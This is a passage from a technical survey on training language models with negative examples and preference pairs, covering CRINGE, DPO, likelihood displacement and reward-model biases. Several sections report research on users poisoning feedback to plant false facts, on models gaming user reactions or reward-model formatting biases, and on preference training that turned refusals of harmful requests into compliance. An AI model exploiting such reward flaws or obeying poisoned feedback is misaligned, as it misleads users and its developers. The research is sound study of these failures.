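The missing comparison appears in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023). The study analysed about 228,000 conversations with BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Users could give any reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down, with a reason, but they rated fewer than one reply in twenty.

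Three crowdworkers then judged samples of the replies. They rated as good 89.7% of the liked replies and 82.5% of those without a vote, but also 38% of the replies flagged as off-topic and 53% of those flagged as nonsensical. If the samples are typical, about half of all thumbs-down replies were good, and a penalty based directly on users' votes would discourage those too.

Xu, Ju and colleagues therefore trained a reward model on the crowdworkers' judgements, users' votes and safety data, and used it to label all the chatbot's replies. They tested the options on a three-billion-parameter version of the chatbot. In the table, approval is the share of new replies that the reward model rates as good.

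| Training data added | Loss | Approval | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| public collections, including DECODE and FITS | CRINGE | 82.9% | 16.3 |
| public collections and users' votes | CRINGE | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| public collections and replies rated good by the reward model | likelihood on those replies | 90.3% | 16.6 |
| public collections and replies rated good or bad by the reward model | CRINGE | 90.4% | 17.5 |
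| the same, second round | CRINGE | 94.5% | 17.8 |

Adding the bad replies to the good ones raised approval by only 0.1 points and F1 by 0.8, the latter a modest sign of benefit. The second round helped more, but it added new good replies as well as bad ones, and the reward model supplied both the labels and the scores. The failure of the public collections supports the view that negative examples must resemble the model's own mistakes.

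Xu, Ju and colleagues trained the full model, BlenderBot 3x, in three rounds. Crowdworkers rated 85.3% of its replies as good before this training and 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after successive rounds. From the second round, rules also flagged repeated phrases and poor punctuation. In a public trial, thumbs up rose from 2.12% to 3.47% of replies and thumbs down fell from 1.63% to 1.40%, although users flagged slightly more replies as nonsensical. These results are the strongest evidence that a method containing CRINGE improves conversation, but they don't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of training on good replies.

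### When a penalty needs a positive example

The safety results showed how much the two kinds of example depend on each other. The three-billion-parameter model trained on the reward model's labels gave safe replies in only 59.8% of the most hostile conversations. Penalising known unsafe replies with CRINGE raised this only to 64.8%, and approval fell from 90.4% to 71.3% because the model often became incoherent. Xu, Ju and colleagues suggest that it had too few examples of what to say about sensitive subjects, and its own alternatives were apparently not good enough.

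Training the model to give a polite refusal in those contexts made it almost perfectly safe. But when the refusal was always the same, the model also used it in harmless conversations, and approval fell to 39.7%. With refusals that named the topic, approval was 87.7%. The researchers then used the refusals as negative examples in safe conversations, which kept 99.6% of replies safe in the most hostile conversations and brought approval back to 90.4%. As with replies in CausalDialogue, the same kind of refusal is a positive example in one context and a negative example in another. Here the penalty clearly helped the model tell the contexts apart.

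### Malicious and misleading votes

Some users give wrong feedback on purpose. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) simulated such "trolls" in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, using messages whose correct safety labels they knew. They trained a classifier on 200 messages. It misclassified 4% of test messages when all the training labels were honest, and 31% when half the training data came from trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

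Their best filter compares each label with the prediction of a classifier trained on other parts of the data. It drops every user who disagrees with the predictions too often, then drops any remaining labels that disagree. This cut the error rate to 12%, close to the 8% achieved by removing exactly the wrong labels. But against trolls who write only unsafe messages and mark them all as safe, the filter raised the error rate from 21% to 28%. On the real votes from BlenderBot 3, filtering out suspicious users raised a reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%.

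Later attacks target the conversational model itself. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that one ordinary user, with only prompts and votes, could plant false facts in a model trained on feedback, and that the changes affected all users. Honest votes can also mislead. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, a 2025 analysis of chat logs, includes a user who praised a model for replies that broke its safety rules.

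Users also react to more than the quality of a reply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to attract "love" reactions, which people often gave to affectionate farewells. When that reward was weighted heavily, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes repeated the word. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on commercial chat models, reports that users seldom reward a clarifying question but often reward the final answer. A model that predicts thumbs up therefore favours long answers over questions. The developers use such predictions only as an extra score when ranking candidate replies, and don't train the chat model on them directly.

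### Comparisons with other penalties

Adolphs and colleagues did not test ExMATE, the penalty designed for CausalDialogue. Tuan and Wang's *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (2024) compares ExMATE with the unlikelihood loss and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for preference pairs, but not with CRINGE. Its formula for ExMATE averages the log-probability over the reply's tokens, and its experiments used the public CausalDialogue code, so the original experiments probably averaged too. With averaging, the penalty doesn't vanish for long replies.

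On CausalDialogue, the unlikelihood loss widened the gap between a reply's probabilities in the right and wrong branches but raised perplexity. ExMATE widened the gap and lowered perplexity, and DPO did neither. The gap is a weak measure, though, because Tuan and Wang compute it from the probabilities of whole replies, which differed by less than 10⁻²⁶. Even a large relative gain would hardly change the model's output.

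They also trained models on a collection of assistant conversations and asked GPT-4 to compare the replies. It preferred ExMATE to DPO in 47% of cases and DPO to ExMATE in 40%. DPO led by 36% to 32% when it followed likelihood training. These margins are too small to establish that either method gives better replies, and Tuan had also helped to devise ExMATE.

Other losses now compete with CRINGE for data labelled only good or bad. *KTO* (2024) gives each reply a reward r, which is higher the more probable the trained model makes the reply relative to the original model. Training then increases

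- σ(r − z) for a good reply
- σ(z − r) for a bad reply

where z is a reference point and σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Because σ flattens out, a bad reply far below the reference point gets almost no further push. KTO does not choose a replacement, however. If the model has already learned the good replies, it tends to "scatter" the probability taken from bad ones, which is the "gravel" problem again. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) instead trains the reward as a classifier's logit, so that thumbs-up replies score near 1 and thumbs-down replies near 0. Research on such labels continues in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026).

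### The pairwise version

A good/bad label says nothing about how two acceptable replies compare. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, adapted the loss to preference pairs. For a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻ to the same context x, they define the margin

M = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

and multiply the ordinary CRINGE training loss by a gate:

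L = σ((b − M)/τ) × (L_likelihood + α L_CRINGE)

The bias b sets how large the margin must be before the gate closes, and τ sets how gradually it closes. For example, if "tofu" is preferred to "steak" and their original probabilities are 0.30 and 0.40, the gate is 0.57 with b = 0 and τ = 1. If training changes the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.05, the gate falls to 0.08, and the pair has little further effect. Training can also lower the loss by widening the margin directly, because a wider margin closes the gate.

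Xu, Lee and colleagues first tested repetition in GPT-2, which repeated about 15 three-word sequences per reply, compared with 0.9 in human text. One round of training with the original CRINGE loss cut this to 1.2, and the pairwise version cut it to 1.4. F1, which measures overlap with human replies, fell from 11.7 to 11.3 with the original loss but rose to 12.4 with the pairwise one.

They then trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama model to follow instructions, using human preferences from the AlpacaFarm benchmark. Language models judged its answers to 805 prompts against those of an older OpenAI model.

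| Training | Win rate, one round | Win rate, two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| likelihood only | 36.7% | – |
| original CRINGE | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| DPO | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| pairwise CRINGE | 52.0% | 54.7% |

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, scored 48.5%. The pairwise version clearly beat the original, which treated every preferred reply as good and every rejected one as bad. A rejected reply may be only slightly worse than the preferred one. The pairwise version led DPO by 1.8 points after one round and 1.1 after two, differences that could be due to the choice of prompts. The best penalty weights were only 0.005 to 0.01, so the comparison between the two replies probably mattered more than the penalty on individual words.

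## Preference pairs and the loss of probability from good replies

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Xu, Lee and colleagues compared with pairwise CRINGE, raises the probability of a preferred reply relative to that of a rejected one. The loss doesn't prevent the preferred reply's own probability from falling. In practice, both replies often become less probable, and the lost probability can go to replies worse than either.

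### From a reward to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from reinforcement learning with human feedback. In that method, developers first train a reward model on people's choices between two replies. They assume that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ with probability

σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where r is the reward and σ is the same function as in KTO. This assumption is known as the Bradley–Terry model. Developers then train the language model to earn a high reward without drifting far from a frozen copy of itself, called the reference model. The goal is to maximise

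average reward − β × average of log( p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) )

Both averages run over the model's own replies. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures drift, and β sets its price. The best possible model for this goal has a known form:

p(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for the reward:

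r(x, y) = β log( p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Since Z(x) is the same for both replies, it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The result is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

L_DPO = − log σ( β log[ p(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ p(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x) ] )

A training step on this loss moves the parameters in the direction

β w ( ∇log p(y⁺ | x) − ∇log p(y⁻ | x) )

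The first gradient raises the likelihood of the preferred reply, and the second is the raw log-probability penalty that He and Glass used. The weight w starts at 0.5. It falls towards 0 as the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, and rises towards 1 if it becomes less so. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without the weight.

The Bradley–Terry assumption also limits what DPO can learn. If 73% of people prefer tofu to soup and 73% prefer soup to steak, the model implies that 88% prefer tofu to steak. Real preferences need not follow this pattern. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a larger network cannot remove the resulting error, because any model that gives each reply a single score has the same limitation.

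### The first step on the vegetarian example

Suppose "tofu" is preferred to "steak" and β is 0.1. At the first step, the model and the reference are identical, so the weight on both gradients is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. The table again uses a learning rate of 1.

| Next word | Before | Logit change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| steak | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0.38 |
| tofu | 0.30 | +0.05 | 0.32 |
| soup | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
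| gravel | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The logits of "soup" and "gravel" do not change because the two gradients cancel for every word that is in neither reply. When each logit moves independently, as here, the probability of "tofu" must rise, because its logit rises and no other logit does.

The loss fades slowly. With β at 0.1, the weight w halves only when the ratio of the probability of "tofu" to that of "steak" has grown 59,049-fold. By then, "tofu" would have a probability of 0.996, and "soup", also a good answer, would have fallen from 0.20 to 0.003.

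Developers often track the share of pairs in which the preferred reply has become more likely relative to the rejected one since training began. This pair counts as a success after one step, although "steak" is still the likelier word. Wills and colleagues point out that this share can rise while both replies become less likely, so a rise doesn't prove that the model's replies are better.

### Why "No" can lose to "Yes"

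In a real network, logits do not change independently. The network computes each word's logit by multiplying a shared internal state by that word's vector, and training changes both the state and the vectors.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the state and the vectors are single numbers measuring agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. A developer prefers "No" to "Never". Since "No" is higher on this scale, the loss pushes the state upwards. If the state rises by 1, each word's logit changes by that word's number.

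| Word | Before | Logit change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 0.60 | −1 | 0.41 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.30 | −2 | 0.08 |
| Yes | 0.10 | +1 | 0.51 |

"No" was twice as likely as "Never" and is now more than five times as likely, as the loss requires, but the most likely answer is now "Yes". A real update would also change the vectors of "No" and "Never", which would push the probability of "No" up, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

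In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed this reversal in real models. They use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred replies during such training. Earlier researchers had blamed limited model capacity, long replies, conflicting examples or the likelihood training that usually comes first. Razin and colleagues therefore used the simplest case they could. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, which asked it to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. The table gives averages over ten prompts at the point of the largest fall.

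| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred word | Words of different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | – |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | – |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

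Some of these drops in probability are harmless. When "Yes" lost probability to "yes" or to "Yes" with a space in front, the meaning stayed the same. The damage came from pairs with similar meanings, such as "No" and "Never". Such words have similar vectors, and the difference between them may point towards an unrelated or opposite meaning. Skipping the initial likelihood training gave similar results, as did using IPO, a related loss.

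### Refusals that became compliance

Razin and colleagues then used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. This can happen, for example, when a pair contains two refusals of the same request. Penalizing one can also make the other less likely, and a harmful answer may gain the probability they lose. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the same research in which Gemma-2B at first refused to explain how terrorists could infiltrate a government agency but complied after DPO.

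To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the network's internal states. Let S⁺ be the sum of the states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred reply, and S⁻ the same sum for the rejected reply. The score is

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺

where the dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. Roughly, the first product reflects how far the penalty on the rejected reply also pulls down the preferred one, and the second how far the preferred reply's own push holds it up. If S⁺ is (3, 1), a rejected reply with S⁻ = (3, 0) scores −1 and one with S⁻ = (−1, 3) scores −10. A higher score means more similar replies and a greater risk of displacement.

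The score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while measures based on shared words or other comparisons of internal states did not. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals more effectively than adding a likelihood term for the preferred reply did.

This is a problem for hard negatives, which are rejected replies that closely resemble the preferred one. They help a classifier learn fine distinctions, but in DPO the resemblance can lower the preferred reply's probability. The same caution applies to minimal edits, which the next section covers as training data for reward models.

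### Squeezing

In the vegetarian example, the two pushes cancel for words in neither reply. With longer replies, they cancel this way only where the replies first differ. Suppose the preferred reply ends "tofu with rice" and the rejected one ends "steak with chips". After "tofu" and "steak", the preceding text differs, so each later token of the rejected reply receives the raw log-probability penalty at a fraction of its full strength. As in the earlier examples, this penalty shifts probability towards the most likely tokens.

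Ren and Sutherland (2025) call this the squeezing effect. They showed that it also occurs in a simple classifier with a softmax output, so it does not depend on language or a deep network. When they penalised a class that was already improbable, nearly every other class lost probability to the most probable one. Mouiche and Bahi (2026) reproduced that experiment in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, then measured squeezing in Pythia-410M, a small language model, trained with DPO on conversations with assistants.

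The log-probability of preferred replies fell by 11.9 and that of rejected replies by 26.4, so the margin in favor of preferred replies grew by 14.5. The log-probability of the model's own top-ranked outputs rose by 5.9. A fall of 11.9 makes a whole reply about 150,000 times less probable, but over a reply of 100 tokens it would raise perplexity by only about 13%.

The effect varies greatly by model and dataset. With the same data, preferred replies lost 6.2 in Qwen1.5-7B and almost nothing in LLaMA-7B. On another dataset, LLaMA-7B's preferred replies gained 1.1.

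### How the penalty's role changes during training

A single step shows where probability goes at one moment, but thousands of steps may have a different combined effect. Wang and colleagues studied this with a method they call endpoint probing. They let the fully trained model answer a set of held-out prompts and treat those answers as the endpoint. At each saved stage of training, they then ask whether a small step on one part of the loss would make the endpoint more or less probable:

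δ = ∇L_end · ∇L_part

L_end is the likelihood loss on the final model's answers, and L_part is either the push on good replies or the penalty on bad ones. A positive δ means this part moves the model towards its final answers. Because gradients add, Wang and colleagues can measure the two parts separately on the same model. When they took real steps, δ predicted the change in L_end almost perfectly.

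They applied the method to DPO and to two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. These let the model write replies during training and reward or penalise them according to their advantage, which is how far the reward exceeds expectations. In GRPO, the model writes several replies to the same prompt, and

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four replies earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. A decent reply can therefore become a negative example if the rest of its group is better. Both methods stop penalising a token once its probability has fallen by a set fraction since the model wrote it, which limits how far a single round of training can push it down.

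| Training | Push on good replies | Penalty on bad replies |
|---|---|---|
| penalty alone | – | towards the final answers, more weakly over time |
| DPO, prompts like those in training | towards | no clear effect |
| DPO, a different set of prompts | towards at first, away later | away at first, towards later |
| PPO and GRPO | towards | away |

On the different prompts, the DPO penalty first held the model back from its final answers and later pushed it towards them. This reversal occurred in both Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B. It also occurred when Qwen3-1.7B generated its own pairs during training and a reward model ranked them, so ordinary DPO's use of old replies does not explain it.

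In PPO and GRPO, the two parts nearly cancelled. Wang and colleagues think the penalty sustains exploration by keeping the model from settling on the replies it currently favours. But part of the cancellation may be arithmetic, because GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group, and the penalised replies come from the same model as the rewarded ones and probably resemble them.

The endpoint is what the model says after training, which may not be good. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the DPO result by removing either the penalty early in training or the push on good replies late in training, when each was working against the endpoint. Both changes lowered the trained model's win rate against the model before DPO, as judged by GPT-5.5. Evidently, a part of the training that works against the final answers can still help, perhaps by limiting the other part's effect.

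Their staged variant of DPO shifts weight from one part to the other:

L = 2(1 − λ) L_positive + 2λ L_negative

λ rises from 0 to 1 during training. In the schedule for Qwen3-1.7B, the model trains only on preferred replies for 100 steps, matches ordinary DPO at step 150, and trains only on the penalty from step 200. Ordinary DPO beat the earlier model in 72.1% of comparisons, while alternative staged schedules reached between 83.6% and 87.9%. For Llama3-8B, the figures were 67.1% and between 69.5% and 77.5%.

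This need not conflict with the test in which removing the early penalty did harm, because that test scored the model before the penalty had returned and did not double the remaining part as the staged loss does. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the gains, since they are large and several schedules achieved them. Longer answers could account for some of the improvement, since the judge's win rates were not adjusted for length.

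The evidence for staged reinforcement learning is weaker. In one GRPO experiment, the chosen schedule never weakened the penalty by more than 0.1%. A change that small seems unlikely to have produced the reported gain.

### Penalising improbable replies less

Mouiche and Bahi argue that a penalty does most harm when the rejected reply is already improbable. Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected reply's term in the DPO loss by a gate:

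g = σ(50 × (s − 0.10))

Here s is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the rejected reply, which equals 1 divided by the reply's perplexity. At s = 0.20, the gate is 0.99 and training proceeds almost as usual. The gate falls to 0.50 at s = 0.10 and to 0.08 at s = 0.05. A second version uses the reply's least probable tokens instead of the mean, with a different threshold.

The table compares these with other changes to DPO on Pythia-410M. DPO-Shift weakens the penalty equally for all pairs, IPO trains toward a fixed lead of the good reply over the bad one, and Cal-DPO trains each reply's score toward a fixed target. The figures are changes in log-probability.

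| Training | Preferred replies | Lead over rejected replies | Unrelated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | +14.5 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | +14.8 | −25.1 |
| IPO | −1.0 | +8.5 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | +7.8 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO, mean | +1.2 | +8.5 | −1.4 |
| Gate-DPO, least probable tokens | +1.3 | +8.9 | −3.9 |

Gating reversed the fall in the probability of preferred replies in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Mouiche and Bahi tried. But IPO and Cal-DPO, which limit the lead of preferred over rejected replies, had already removed most of that fall. IPO and the first gated version reached the same lead, so a lead of that size does not require even a small fall in the probability of preferred replies.

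It is uncertain whether people would notice the difference, because no people judged the replies. The gated models won all 32 comparisons judged by GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. All the comparisons used the same 30 prompts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 32 independent results would be.

### Changing the measure of drift

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces displacement to the KL divergence. Let t be a reply's probability divided by its probability in the reference model. Each reply adds to the divergence in proportion to t log t, which is lowest at t = 0.37, not at t = 1. This does no harm when the sum covers all possible replies, because their probabilities must add up to one. But Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss fits equally well with a version of the problem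 that sums only over replies in the training data. Under mild assumptions, the best solutions to that version leave each of those replies, preferred or rejected, with at most 37% of its original probability.

SquaredPO replaces t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1, where t is a reply's current probability divided by its original probability. The resulting loss is DPO with β divided by t separately for each reply. If the preferred reply's probability halves, its term in the loss falls twice as far as under DPO, so training resists the decline more strongly. If the rejected reply falls to a tenth of its original probability, its term is ten times as large as under DPO, so the loss approaches zero sooner.

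Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to compare its summaries with those of the original model.

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

DPO became much worse with further training. Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in its first pass, 99.6% kept losing it in each of the next three passes, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. Preferred summaries still lost some probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. SquaredPO never clearly improved on the original model either. It prevented damage from overtraining, which a developer could also avoid by stopping after one pass. On two benchmarks of general chat, the methods scored almost the same after one pass, with DPO slightly ahead.

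### Pairs with little difference in quality

Other remedies change how training uses the pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses UltraFeedback, a collection of replies rated by language models. In about half its pairs, the ratings differ by less than one point. DPO gave better results on 5,000 pairs with large gaps than on 5,000 with small ones.

The MixDPO method first applies DPO to the clearer pairs, starting with those that have the largest gaps. For the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5, it then trains only on the preferred reply, by maximizing its likelihood. The table compares MixDPO with ordinary DPO and with SelectiveDPO, which discards difficult pairs. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure wins against older GPT-4 models, and AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for length. MT-Bench gives a score out of 10.

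| Training of LLaMA-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| likelihood only | 3.7% | 3.9% | 4.82 |
| DPO | 9.4% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| SelectiveDPO | 8.9% | 20.5% | 5.82 |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 16.6% | 6.17 |

Pang and colleagues conclude that MixDPO consistently improves on DPO, but it did worse than DPO on Arena-Hard. The method is sensitive to its threshold. When they raised it from 0.5 to 1, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell to 6.5%, below that of ordinary DPO. At 1.5, the score was 3.8%, about the same as before any preference training. Much of the benefit seems to come from penalizing clearly inferior replies, and replacing too many of these penalties with likelihood training removes it.

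A small gap in ratings differs from the similarity that Razin and colleagues measured. "For dinner I had tofu" and "For dinner I had steak" differ in one word, but a judge who knows that the speaker is a vegetarian would rate them far apart. MixDPO would therefore apply DPO to that pair despite the similar wording. Conversely, two equally good answers may share few words.

Chen and colleagues call a pair difficult when the reference model gives its two replies similar probabilities, and they train on these pairs without a preference loss. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model's output layer. It checks whether each change raises the preferred reply's probability and lowers the rejected one's, not only whether the gap between them widens, then combines these yes-or-no results into a direction for the update. Chen and colleagues report higher length-adjusted win rates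 than existing methods on Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They also report changes in the probabilities of individual pairs that are consistent with less displacement.

### Advice that stops at sympathy

Preference training can still be useful despite displacement. In the MixDPO experiments, ordinary DPO raised LLaMA-3-8B's Arena-Hard score from 3.9% to 20.4% after the model had already had likelihood training on good conversations. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) found that preference training largely removed a specific fault in advice that imitation training had not fixed.

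The fault, which Ariel and Laban call "goal displacement", is offering comfort in place of help. The term comes from sociology and is unrelated to likelihood displacement. In one of their examples, a person who has just lost a job is scared, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A good answer acknowledges the fear and then explains how to claim unemployment benefit, work out monthly spending and keep health insurance. A bad one advises taking time to process the news and leaves out the practical steps. Raters imagine the reply without its purely supportive sentences and judge whether a useful answer remains.

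They tested three public versions of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, one saved after each stage of training: pretraining, likelihood training on instructions, and DPO. The middle column covers 65 scenarios that combine distress with a practical constraint, like the one about the lost job. The last column adds another 65 in which a calm user has a plan that cannot work.

| Version | Fault when the user is distressed | Fault in all 130 scenarios |
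|---|---|---|
| pretrained | 52.3% | 30.8% |
| after likelihood training | 52.3% | nearly unchanged |
| after DPO | 13.8% | 7.7% |

The drop from 52.3% to 13.8% means about 25 fewer bad answers out of 65, too many to be due to chance. But two language models scored the replies, and on this measure such judges agreed only moderately with outside human raters. The test also covers only the first reply in a conversation.

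It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty, because the DPO stage added new preferred replies as well as rejected ones, and Ariel and Laban had no version trained by likelihood on the preferred replies alone. The opposite fault, giving practical advice to someone who wants only sympathy, instead declined mostly during likelihood training.

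## Counterfactual rewrites for training reward models

A conversational model trained with a reward model also learns the reward model's errors. A common error is to favour replies for their length or formatting. Researchers have tried to correct this with counterfactual rewrites, which change one quality of a reply and leave the rest unchanged.

### How a preference for lists grows

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from a collection behind many open reward models. When only one reply in a pair contained a list, it was the preferred reply 65.5% of the time. Suppose a reward model cannot tell which reply has the better content. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it then fits the data best by scoring lists higher by

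log(0.655 / 0.345) = 0.64

A moderate tendency toward lists in the training data becomes a fixed rule in the reward model, which always scores a reply with a list above an otherwise equal reply without one. When Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote replies as lists, the models they tested preferred the list version 89.5% of the time.

Training the conversational model can amplify the bias again. In the ideal solution from which DPO is derived, an extra reward r multiplies a reply's odds by e^(r/β). With β at 0.1, an extra reward of 0.64 multiplies the odds of a list by about 600, so a model that used lists in a fifth of its replies would use them in more than 99%. Real training usually stops short of this ideal but moves the model in the same direction. OpenAI's "goblin" problem also began with a small bias in a reward.

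Very few bad labels are enough to bias a reward model towards formatting. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes adding pairs of identically worded responses to clean data and wrongly labelling the formatted version as better. The labels favoured bold text in 0.7% of the training pairs and lists in 1.4%. The reward model then preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. Filtering the data reduced the bias but also made the model worse at judging ordinary replies.

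Reward models are not always wrong to prefer lists. People in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues often liked lists too. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for vague or jargon-filled replies.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of a reward model's mistake. A user asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. The reward model gave 4.8 to a reply that reached 24 in numbered steps, and 2.4 to one that only stated 4. Removing the step-by-step explanation from the first reply lowered its score by 3.6, although the answer was wrong either way.

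### Rewriting one quality at a time

A developer must notice such biases before correcting them one by one. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposes Crome, a method that needs no list of biases. Crome starts from "causal" attributes, the qualities that should determine a reply's score, such as accuracy. All other features, including most differences in length and style, count as "spurious".

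For each question, a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names five causal attributes and describes what strengthens or weakens each one. It then rewrites the preferred reply to be worse, and the rejected reply to be better, on one attribute at a time. It is instructed to leave everything else unchanged, and a further prompt is used to check the result.

In one example, a user asks for a table of two possible causes of global warming. The preferred reply lists greenhouse gases and changes in land use, such as cleared forests, explains that the gases trap heat, and notes that there are other causes. The rejected reply has a similar table with less explanation, and refers to a "Table 1" that it does not contain. Gemini listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the attributes. The accompanying table shows four of its attempts to make the preferred reply worse.

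| Attribute | Intended change | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy | greenhouse gases now "make the sky brighter" | the note about other causes disappears |
| clarity | the explanation of trapped heat and the forest example disappear | the reply is less complete |
| format | the table becomes running text | little else changes |
| conciseness | filler and repetition appear | a new sentence contradicts the one before it |

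The contradiction is that cleared land reflects less sunlight in one sentence and more in the next. All four rewrites passed the check, but it rejected an attempt to make the other reply more concise that had removed the table's header row.

Each accepted rewrite forms a preference pair with its original. The preferred reply, for instance, should score higher than its less accurate version.

Crome also takes two replies to the same question, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. In one example, two answers about a Renaissance comedy follow a programmer's question about data-transmission standards. Neither answer helps the programmer, so neither should get a higher reward for being longer or better formatted. As with the branches in CausalDialogue, the right label depends on what came before the reply.

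### The loss and the training data

The reward model trains on both kinds of pair with the loss

L = − Σ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) − (λ/2) Σ [ log σ(d) + log σ(−d) ]

The first sum covers the original preference pairs and the rewrites. The second covers the ties, where d is the difference between the two scores, and λ is 1. The tie term is lowest when d is zero. (The published formula has the opposite sign in front of this term, which would drive tied scores apart and is presumably a misprint.)

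Suppose the reward model gives "tofu" a score of 2 and "steak" a score of 0 as replies about the vegetarian's dinner. The first term is only 0.13, so training changes the scores little. If the two replies again score 2 and 0 after a question about train times, the tie term pushes the scores together with a strength of σ(2) − 0.5, or 0.38.

The original 60,000 or so pairs came from UltraFeedback. Gemini produced roughly ten rewrites and one tie for each, or about 660,000 new pairs. Srivastava and colleagues used a reward model trained only on the original data to remove easy cases, such as rewrites that it already ranked correctly with at least 80% confidence. The final set had roughly 210,000 pairs, about 3.5 times as many as the original. This filter concentrates training on informative pairs, but it also tends to keep mislabelled ones, because a good reward model ranks them in the opposite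 order from their labels.

### Gains in safety and reasoning, but not in chat

The main comparison is with RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs containing answers to other questions. The table gives accuracy for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two replies. reWordBench repeats the test after changes such as typos, paraphrases and added quotation marks, which should not affect the choice. Srivastava and colleagues reconstructed reWordBench because its data was not public.

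| Test | Original pairs only | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench, chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |

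Crome's improvement in the average is far larger than the variation between three training runs, but it comes almost entirely from safety and reasoning. Across three base models and two ways of building the reward model, Crome did worse than RRM on ordinary chat in five of six comparisons and on hard chat in three of six. So the evidence is weak that Crome helps a reward model judge conversation.

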